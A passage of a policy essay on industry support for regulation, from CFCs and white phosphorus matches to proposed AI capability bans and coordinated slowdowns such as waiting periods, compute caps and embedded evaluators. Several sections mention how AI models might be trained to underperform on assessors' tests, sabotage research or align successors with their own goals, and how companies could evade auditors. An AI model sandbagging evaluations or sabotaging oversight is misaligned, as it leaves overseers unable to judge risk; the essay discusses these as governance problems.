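Patent data support Parson. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, compared patents on 14 possible substitutes with patents on other industrial chemicals and found that the treaty raised the number on the substitutes by about 400%, or 135% by a more cautious method. The number climbed gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Companies that had been hiding finished inventions should have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed. This is good evidence against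 a secret breakthrough, though DuPont could still have expected to win the race to develop substitutes.

Fear of regulation probably explains the timing best. The environmental group NRDC had sued EPA for failing to act on CFCs, and the settlement required a decision on domestic production. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* argues that American companies would have been at a disadvantage if they alone had faced a ban. NRDC has an interest in stressing its lawsuit, but Maxwell and Briscoe also found that DuPont's environmental manager thought strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted. DuPont had already lost business to Europe over spray cans, so it had good reason to prefer a treaty that covered its rivals.

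The three explanations overlap, because worse news about ozone made regulation more likely, and regulation created the market for substitutes. But DuPont dropped its research on substitutes when the threat of regulation receded and revived it when the threat returned, so the prospect of owning a replacement had not been enough to make it hold back.

### Replacing the replacement

DuPont committed more than $75 million to substitutes in 1988 and 1989, but many customers didn't want them. Electronics companies learned to clean circuit boards with water, or to make boards that needed no cleaning. DuPont thus lost what Maxwell and Briscoe call the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. European makers of spray cans chose cheap hydrocarbons, and so did German refrigerator makers after a Greenpeace campaign.

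DuPont had hoped to meet as much as 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs. When environmental groups sought to ban many HCFCs too, DuPont argued that the industry needed them during the transition, but Congress limited them anyway. Falkner concludes that the chemical industry never found a solution that benefited everyone, a more pessimistic view than Maxwell and Briscoe's.

The same thing happened a generation later. The Intercept (2018) reports that Chemours, which DuPont had spun off in 2015, met the head of the EPA in 2017 to promote its newest coolants and sought help holding off greener alternatives. A company that owns a replacement may support a ban on the old product and then resist anything safer than its own.

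### Chevron's own process

Chevron replaced hydrofluoric acid (HF) at its Salt Lake City refinery with an ionic liquid, the salt-based catalyst described earlier. Timken (2017), in *ISOALKY Technology*, traces the research to 1999. Chevron ran a pilot plant that made a tenth of a barrel a day, then a demonstration unit a hundred times as large. In 2016 it decided to convert the refinery and formed an alliance with Honeywell UOP, which has the exclusive right to license the process to other refiners.

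Chevron built the new reactor while the old unit was still running and reused the equipment that prepares the feed and separates the products. Weber (2024), in *A New Era for Alkylation*, reports that the HF unit shut down on December 1, 2020, and that the refinery was making alkylate to specification again by January 30. The replacement, an ionic liquid, fills 3–6% of the reactor, compared with 50–80% for HF. Weber works for Honeywell UOP, but he acknowledges that the plant was using more of a secondary catalyst than planned.

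An ordinary refinery that pays to replace HF still makes the same gasoline. Chevron also gained a demonstration plant that is useful for selling licences. *Chevron's Salt Lake City refinery starts up ISOALKY unit* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2021) called the plant the first of its kind at commercial scale. A neighbouring refinery chose the process later that year.

A ban on HF could be worth a lot to the owners of this technology. Replacing every American HF unit would cost roughly $8 billion to $11.5 billion at the prices of earlier projects. If half the refineries chose ionic liquids and paid 5% of the cost in licence fees (both figures are guesses), the fees would total $200 million to $290 million, at least twice what Chevron spent on its own conversion.

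Timken presented to a working group of the Los Angeles air regulator, which was then considering phasing out HF. She described the process as commercially viable, with costs comparable to the older technologies, but didn't ask for a ban in her slides. Chevron's case therefore shows that owning a replacement can make restraint more attractive, but it is not evidence of lobbying against rivals.

### What an AI developer could own

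A developer could sell its filters, monitoring software or safety tests to other AI companies. These products are used alongside a dangerous capability and don't replace it. The seller would gain from a rule requiring every developer to monitor its models, but would lose customers if everyone stopped offering the capability.

Narrow products come closer to a replacement. A company that only wants to fix its software can use Anthropic's code scanner instead of accessing the underlying model directly, but the scanner is not enough for professional testers, who need working exploits. The dangerous model also still exists on Anthropic's computers.

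Claude Opus 5, which is much better at finding software flaws than at exploiting them, may be the nearest equivalent to a new refrigerant. If a law barred companies from selling exploit-writing models to the public, a developer that could separate the two skills would have an advantage. But any rival can leave out training on cyber tasks, as Anthropic did, at no cost. That would put the developer in the last row of the profit table, where the rule lowers both companies' profits. A method for confining dangerous knowledge to a removable module might be harder to copy, but the researchers who developed one have published it.

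A good safety record does not give customers a substitute for the withheld capability, but it can become valuable if a law requires rivals to match it. A developer that has already paid for strong security and testing would need to spend little more to comply, while a careless competitor would have to pay for all of it at once.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics see this last possibility as the real motive behind calls for AI regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the companies they cover instead of the public. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

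Compliance tends to cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. Suppose a rule costs every developer $20 million a year. That is about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in July 2026, but 20% for a company with revenue of $100 million.

Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California safety law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The exemption is the better argument, because DuPont's customers had been its political allies for years and its 1988 announcement still left them worrying about supplies for equipment worth billions of dollars. But even with such an exemption, a company just above the limit would spend 4% of its revenue complying with the rule in the example.

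The exemption also does little to answer LeCun. A rule that made developers block misuse after release would be expensive for Anthropic to follow and nearly impossible for a company that publishes its weights. It would remove some of Anthropic's competition, but it would also close attackers' easiest way around restrictions, so someone with no stake in Anthropic might support it too.

Companies that ask for regulation can't be sure of getting the kind they want. DuPont got a tax and limits on its substitutes, and in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its best models off the market. These setbacks show that seeking regulation is a risky way to pursue an advantage, though they don't prove that either company had good motives.

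A firm's motive for supporting a rule is a poor test of the rule. The EPA estimated in 1988 that the cuts in CFCs would save 3.7 million people from dying of skin cancer by 2075, and those people would benefit whether or not DuPont made money. Better tests are whether the rule reduces the danger and whether rivals can comply at a reasonable cost. An AI developer could make compliance cheaper by giving away its safety methods, as the Diamond Match Company did with its patent on a safer match in 1911, but the developer would then lose the advantage that made the rule profitable.

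## Banning a capability for everyone at once

When a government bans a dangerous capability, a company that gives it up no longer loses customers to rivals under the same law. The bans on white phosphorus matches are the classic success. Manufacturers kept making the matches for decades because safer ones cost slightly more, and stopped when governments made them all switch. AI laws have so far mostly banned particular uses, but a bill introduced in the United States in September 2026 would ban capabilities themselves, which are much harder to define and detect.

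### What a penalty changes

In the earlier profit table, two firms make 10 each if both release a dangerous capability and 7 each if both hold back. A firm that releases alone makes 12, and its rival makes 3. Suppose a law imposes an expected penalty *F* on any firm that releases.

If its rival holds back, a firm makes 12 − *F* by releasing and 7 by holding back, so it holds back when *F* is above 5. If its rival releases, it makes 10 − *F* by releasing and 3 by holding back, so it holds back only when *F* is above 7.

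| Expected penalty | Each firm's profit if both release | Profit from releasing alone | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | Both release |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | Both release, though both would prefer mutual restraint |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | Each holds back whatever the other does |

A weak penalty can leave the firms worse off than either no law or a strict one. If the penalty is 4, they pay it and release anyway, so the public is no safer.

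The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. To push it above 7, a regulator that catches half of all violations needs a fine of more than 14. One that catches a tenth needs a fine of more than 70, seven times what each firm earns when both release. A firm may not have that much money, which is one reason to threaten its managers with prison.

A ban removes only part of what a firm loses by giving up a capability. A firm that holds back alone makes 3 instead of 10. Under an effective ban it makes 7, still 3 less than before, because neither firm can sell the capability. Customers lose more under a ban than when one firm holds back alone, because they can't buy the capability from the other firm.

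If the law covers firm A but not firm B, it forces A into unilateral restraint. B releases and A makes 3.

### The match that poisoned its makers

White phosphorus matches were cheap and lit on almost any surface, but the fumes poisoned the people who made them. *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (Ward, 1926) describes the disease, phossy jaw. The gums swelled, teeth fell out, and the jawbone died and discharged pus, sometimes through holes in the cheek. Surgeons might have to remove the whole jaw.

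John Andrews, the secretary of the American Association for Labor Legislation, investigated the industry in 1909 alongside government agents. His report, published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1910), covers 15 of the country's 16 match factories. About 65% of their 3,591 workers were at risk from the fumes, including 95% of the women and 83% of the children under 16. The investigators found more than 150 cases of the disease, at least four of them fatal. At one modern factory, 40 workers had developed the disease, and 15 of them had lost one or both jaws.

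A harmless substitute, phosphorus sesquisulphide, already existed. It added less than 5% to the cost of making matches and required no expensive changes to the factories. One company had put thousands of boxes of the safer matches on sale a few years earlier. The public didn't know about the danger and wouldn't pay the slightly higher price, so the company went back to the poisonous kind. Andrews thought many manufacturers would gladly switch but competition was too intense for any of them to do it alone.

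The French government had a monopoly on matches, which meant no rival could undercut it, and it had to pay for the cases of poisoning. It therefore had strong reasons to switch to the substitute. It did so quickly and banned white phosphorus in 1897.

Other governments first tried to make white phosphorus safer to work with by requiring ventilation, washrooms and dental inspections, and by limiting the amount of phosphorus in each match. The disease became less common but didn't disappear. Britain tried strict regulation for a decade before banning the matches from January 1910. Finland and Denmark had banned white phosphorus in their match factories in the 1870s and, according to Andrews, had seen no cases in the 35 years since.

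Countries that exported matches were reluctant to be the first to ban white phosphorus. Belgian manufacturers said in 1895 that they wanted a ban as soon as other countries would adopt one too. In 1906 seven European countries signed the Berne Convention, which prohibited making, importing or selling white phosphorus matches. Sweden, a major producer, didn't sign. It had banned the sale of these matches at home but let its factories make them for export until 1920. By 1925 more than 20 countries had joined, including Britain, Japan, China and India.

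### The American tax

In the United States, no state wanted to act first and drive its factories to another state, and Congress lacked the power to regulate manufacturing within a state. But Congress could levy taxes, and a 1912 law taxed white phosphorus matches at 2 cents per hundred from July 1913. The law also banned imports from the same date and exports a year later.

The American tax on white phosphorus matches was far higher than the cost of switching, and American manufacturers stopped making them. Before the First World War, the best Japanese matches sold at the port for less than a fifth of a cent a box. The American tax on ten white phosphorus matches would have been more than that.

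The Diamond Match Company owned the American patent on the substitute, so a ban could have left its competitors dependent on it. Diamond had already promised in writing to let others use the patent on equal terms if the law prohibited white phosphorus. President Taft publicly asked Diamond to release the patent, and it did on January 28, 1911, according to Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017). Diamond gave up a possible advantage over its rivals, but it no longer had to compete with cheaper poisonous matches.

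The 1912 law covered white phosphorus only in matches. Some fireworks companies kept putting it in small toys popular with children, and phossy jaw returned. Ward records two deaths among the victims. Children also died after swallowing the toys, some of which looked like sweets. Only three companies used white phosphorus in their fireworks, yet they had the same problem as the match manufacturers. One told the government in 1925 that it wanted to stop but had "felt compelled to continue" until its competitors did, and it asked for a federal ban.

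The match ban was unusually easy to accept and enforce. Customers paid slightly more for a match that worked just as well. Inspectors had 16 factories to visit and soon had a quick test for telling white phosphorus from the safe compounds. Doctors also knew the danger because a surgeon had described nine cases in New York in 1855. An AI capability can be much harder to identify, and customers may have no substitute that works as well for slightly more money.

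### What the European Union prohibits

The European Union's AI Act has banned several practices since February 2025. Like the match law, it mostly restricts particular uses of a technology that remains legal for other purposes.

| Prohibited practice | What remains possible |
|---|---|
| Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Doing so for medical or safety reasons, or in some other settings |
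| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Narrow exceptions, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone | Helping a person assess evidence linked to a crime |
| Collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases | Building a database from more limited sources |
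| Scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them unfairly as a result | Lawful assessments for a specific purpose, such as a loan |

The Act also bans some harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, and the use of biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions.

Most of these prohibitions depend on who uses a system and why. None of them stops a developer from selling a model that can find software flaws or help a biologist alter a virus. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, but the Act does not limit how capable those models can be.

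A ban on a use works best when the user is an organisation that regulators can find and fine, such as an employer or a school. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could have to pay €3.5 billion. If breaking the rule would earn it €400 million, about an 11% chance of paying the full fine would cancel the gain. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital already risks prison, so another law against that use would change little, and the law would instead have to prevent the criminal from getting the capability.

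Banning a tool for everyone is easier when it has no legitimate use. In February 2025 the British government announced plans to make it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to generate sexual images of children. Even that ban depends on what the tool is designed to do, because a general image model might also be able to make such images.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

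The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in Congress, and summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would go much further. It would permanently prohibit AI that matches or exceeds people's cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also prohibit AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

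The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The bill's most important clause may be the one on "precursor" traits, six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of these traits, even within a company. A developer couldn't avoid the law by keeping a model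 off the market or selling it only to vetted customers.

The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought the bill might win some Republican support. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that British lawmakers are also considering a ban on superintelligent AI.

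### Defining and detecting an ability

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. The sponsors themselves said today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill also uses the term "recursive self-improvement" without defining it, and its criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

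The objection is strong. Deception is especially hard to ban, because a model that can write a good detective story probably has most of the skills it needs to deceive someone. A sponsor could answer that the law should cover today's models because they are already dangerous. Sanders thinks it is irresponsible to let companies advance their products when their leaders admit they are losing control. But that answer would require supporters to justify giving up current models, which is harder than justifying a ban on models nobody has built.

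A narrower ban would have to target an ability that developers can remove without ruining the rest of the model. Detailed knowledge of biological weapons is a fairly good candidate, since filtering the training data removed much of it from small models with little damage to their other abilities. Finding software flaws is a poor candidate, because Claude Opus 5 became much better at it even though Anthropic avoided training the model on cyber tasks. A strict ban on that skill could amount to a ban on very good programming models.

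Inspectors would also have to work out what a model can do when a skilled person tries to get the most from it. A poor test result might mean the model lacks the ability, or it might mean the tester prompted it poorly. A developer could train the model to do badly on the official test. Even Anthropic often can't tell from its own tests whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and a government inspector would know the model less well.

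Public sales are relatively easy to detect, but a ban on possession or internal use is much harder to enforce because inspectors would need regular access to companies' computers and staff. Without that access, the chance of punishment could be so low that even a huge fine would be a small expected penalty.

If a ban's limits are unclear and the penalty is severe, cautious companies will also withhold capabilities that the ban doesn't cover. In the earlier example, a capability was worth $1 billion to users and did $1.5 billion of expected harm, so withholding it everywhere benefited society by $500 million. If a vague ban also led companies to drop harmless capabilities worth $600 million, society would lose $100 million overall.

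### Suppliers outside the law

American customs officers could stop a shipment of Swedish matches, but an AI model's weights can be downloaded from abroad. A ban on possession would cover Americans who downloaded a foreign open-weight model, but it would be hard to enforce against individuals and wouldn't apply to an attacker in another country.

Honest companies would be the most likely to obey a ban. In the same example, the ban still benefits society by $200 million if foreign suppliers keep 60% of both the honest and the harmful use going. But if 60% of the harmful use continues and only 20% of the honest use, the ban prevents $600 million of harm and costs users $800 million, so society loses $200 million even though the capability did more harm than good before the ban.

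The European Union's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and its prohibitions also apply to open-source systems. This protects Europeans from some harmful products, but it gives companies no reason to withhold a capability from customers elsewhere.

Casar acknowledges that some people oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek agreements and to use tools such as export controls to keep other countries from developing superintelligence. Until those efforts succeeded, American companies would be like firm A under a law that didn't cover firm B. Finland and Denmark banned white phosphorus in their match factories more than 30 years before the Berne Convention, but they gave up very little, far less than a country would by banning a valuable AI capability alone.

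A national ban that stopped all the leading American developers would probably still delay the most dangerous new abilities, because those developers are months ahead of the open-weight ones. The ban's value would depend on what people did with the extra time.

### Lost benefits and protected incumbents

The technology think tank ITIF (2026) calls a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". It argues that more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. This is a serious objection to the American bill, because a permanent ban on AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks could rule out many systems useful in medicine. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he also hopes for medical breakthroughs. Narrow medical systems might still be legal, but they may not do everything a general model could.

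Some opponents of the ban still support limits on AI companies. The AI researcher Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent ban by one country, but he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, and wants a federal AI agency. A ban that ended when developers met published safety conditions would answer part of his criticism. *Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a separate bill to halt the construction of AI data centres, quotes an October 2025 call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others to prohibit superintelligence. Their proposal would allow the prohibition to end once there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it.

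The sponsors' main reply is that voluntary restraint has failed. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the press release announcing the bill, argues that AI companies haven't backed up their promises to stop. Casar says no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't settle whether those rules should ban a capability altogether.

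Strict rules may also protect large companies, since start-ups would find it harder to afford the bill's development plans and approval process. Andrews found that when European countries regulated white phosphorus rather than banning it, the expensive rules on ventilation, factory design and medical inspections similarly helped to force small match manufacturers out of business. Once a country banned it, manufacturers no longer needed most of those precautions, and in the United States they could all use Diamond's patent.

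An AI ban would be similarly neutral only if it applied to everyone. Exempting vetted developers would preserve some of the benefits, and defenders might need the exemption, but it would give those developers a market their competitors couldn't legally enter.

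## Coordinated limits on the pace of AI development

A shared slowdown should cost each AI company much less than a ban on a dangerous capability, because the companies can still sell the capability later. If they all wait equally long, the leader also keeps about the same lead over its rivals. The heads of several AI companies called for such a slowdown in 2026, but competition law may stop them from arranging it themselves, and some of the proposed limits might delay the most powerful systems by only a few months.

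### What a shared delay costs

In the earlier profit table, two firms make 10 each if both release a dangerous capability and 7 each if both hold it back. If both release it six months late, each firm's profit of 10 is worth about 9.6 today at a discount rate of 8% a year. The delay costs each firm about 0.4, compared with 3 if neither ever releases it.

Each firm would still be tempted to cheat, because if it released on time while the other waited, it would have the market to itself for six months. Somebody therefore has to check that everyone is waiting. A shared delay also keeps the order only among the companies it covers, so a foreign developer outside the arrangement would gain six months on all of them.

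### Calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. The signatories say companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would require, but they do not call for an immediate slowdown.

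Some signatories added conditions. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

In his September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress much faster since the summer. The break-in at Hugging Face had also shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about deception or loss of control from the weaker models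 of the time. He argued that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

He proposed three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
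3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November Amodei turned this into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the development of frontier AI. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who criticises much else in the essay, strongly agrees with both points.

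OpenAI's position is less specific. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rivals (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026). After Amodei's essay, Altman publicly supported pacing and said it would be worthwhile despite its drawbacks (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). He backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

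### Pausing before negotiating

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers all this too little. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. The group therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to it, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

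The disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how long it will take to learn to align superhuman AI. A slowdown in democratic countries might provide a year or two, but if it takes ten years, only an agreement that includes China could provide enough time. Nobody knows how long it will take, which is a reason to try for the agreement early. It is less clear that pausing first would help, because China might see the pause as a chance to catch up.

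AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a simple way to impose a pause. The government would require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models. The companies could keep earning money but would have no computing power left to train new models.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could tell others whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, though they wouldn't slow it down themselves. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. They would come from independent organisations such as METR, and would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process.

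A company could evade evaluators by keeping a project off the systems they can see, or by running it on another company's computers. Evaluators may also hesitate to criticise a company that can end their access, so their right to publish matters a great deal. Under the arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

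### A wait before using new models for research

Amodei's speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, because he wants to prevent AI from building its successors without human intervention or understanding. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version itself.

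annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests how an auditor could time the wait. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's parameters, and for a fixed number of days could use that model internally only for safety testing. The wait might begin at 10 days and rise to 90. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as one version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release a particular model early, for example to counter another model that was already causing damage.

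A hash identifies a model but doesn't show what it can do, so a developer could understate the model's abilities to keep it outside the rule, and annawang proposes penalizing developers whose claims later prove wrong. A developer could also pass off capability research as safety testing, or use the model on computers the auditor doesn't know about. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that because of such hidden computers, even a waiting period needs verified records of how companies use their computing power.

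The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer wait, of about nine months, before a company's own researchers can use a new model. Companies would then often release a model to the public before using it in their own research, which would give society more warning of what AI can do. The wait would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or align its successor with its own goals. People who doubt that AI will speed up research have less reason to object, because if they are right, the rule will hardly slow anything down.

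### Caps on research computing power

Another approach limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to measure that share. The company would log every job on its AI chips, convert the different chips into a common unit, and sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify them. Each report would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had not classified as capability research.

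In Dean and Larsen's illustration, capability research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to about 20%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company could recover part of the cost of slowing down by selling more access to its existing models, and there seems to be demand for it. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power.

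A company could cheat by renting computers that don't appear in its logs or by calling capability research something else. It might do the second without lying, since much research improves both safety and capability. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of its total computing power, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21% for capability research, which is 40% more than the rule allows.

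The AI Futures Project proposes another way to deal with mislabelled research. Companies would spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research, and would have to publish the results of that research and most of its code. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would be giving that work to competitors. But companies might keep their most relevant safety experiments out of the programme to protect trade secrets, so the group would start with a requirement of about 5%.

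The 70% rule has a loophole too. A company could sell its model to an outside firm, let that firm generate training data with it, and buy the data back. The group would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

### Power to block a model

A government could also restrict models case by case. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes legal authority to block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, with fines that are based on a company's worldwide revenue and rise for repeated violations. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but only if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Developers would test their own models, and at least one independent evaluator would publish a review.

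Amodei's November proposal also covers training and internal use. This closes a large gap, because a company that can't release a model could otherwise still use it to build a more capable one.

The difficulty is measuring the risk. The AI Futures Project suggests having several outside assessors, each with access like an employee's, estimate the chance that a company's work will lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates and stop any company whose average exceeded a limit. The group gives roughly 1% a month as an example of a limit, which it admits is enormously high by aviation standards.

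That limit would need to fall as the slowdown went on. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk of disaster every month, the combined risk would be about 42% over 18 months, close to the 40% that the group thinks achievable. If the slowdown stretched the same work over 30 months, the combined risk would be 60%.

The AI Futures Project thinks that if a company trained a model to do badly on assessors' tests, the assessors could usually find out by training the model further on the tested tasks and having other AI systems review the company's research. Political pressure may be harder to guard against. The US government forced Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 over a danger that outside experts disputed, and a hostile official could use a blocking power in the same way. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent secret and arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that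 anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would rather the government made them than the companies.

A cap on research computing power leaves less room for favouritism because the same percentage applies to everyone. But it is cruder, because it would slow careful and reckless companies equally, whereas a limit on risk would reward a company for choosing a safer method.

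### How much time the measures would buy

The estimates below all come from the AI Futures Project or from its model of how AI speeds up AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the model to estimate delays to superintelligence (ASI). In a blog version of their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated the effect of a cap on the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI.

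| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
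| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. For the first, he assumes other research continues during the six weeks, and he thinks the figure is slightly too low. His estimates for the 14-day wait assume the company keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer wait, he assumes it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous.

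A waiting period causes so little delay because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose research would go three times as fast with the newest model as it would without AI, and 2.5 times as fast with the previous one. Work that would have taken 12 months with the newest model then takes 14.4. A long series of such delays adds up, so a 60-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 60 days.

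Even so, 126 days is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. Gould and Bostock's results imply that each day of waiting adds 2.6 days of delay under a 14-day rule but only 2.1 under a 60-day rule. At the second rate, a year's delay would require a wait of almost six months, or longer if the rate kept falling. Amodei's proposal lets an agency extend the wait substantially, so it could achieve a year's delay, but not with the initial wait he suggests.

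An error in the model would affect nearly all of these estimates. If AI speeds up research less than the model assumes, the waiting periods will gain less time, but they will also be less necessary. The comparison between measures is probably more reliable than the number of days. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates a cap about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. It describes combining the two as ideal, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later.

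### Why rivals can't simply agree

Companies could in principle adopt any of these limits by agreement, without a law. American antitrust law, however, restricts agreements between competitors to hold back what they supply. A company may decide on its own to slow down, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with a rival that both will.

In September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly welcomed Amodei's essay. The subscribers say they will get less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their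 case may be weak, because praising a proposal in public is not obviously the same as agreeing to carry it out, but the suit shows why company lawyers would be nervous about more detailed talks.

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new laws to begin. Both may be right, since companies can share test methods without promising to delay anything, but an agreement to wait 60 days or cap research would probably need more protection than a waiver for conversations.

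The companies are unlikely to get that protection soon. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

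The antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a special exemption too. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to excuse rules that restricted competition. Several thought existing law could already allow genuine safety cooperation, but wanted the authorities to give guidance. For example, a company can ask the Department of Justice to state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would help, but it wouldn't stop customers from suing.

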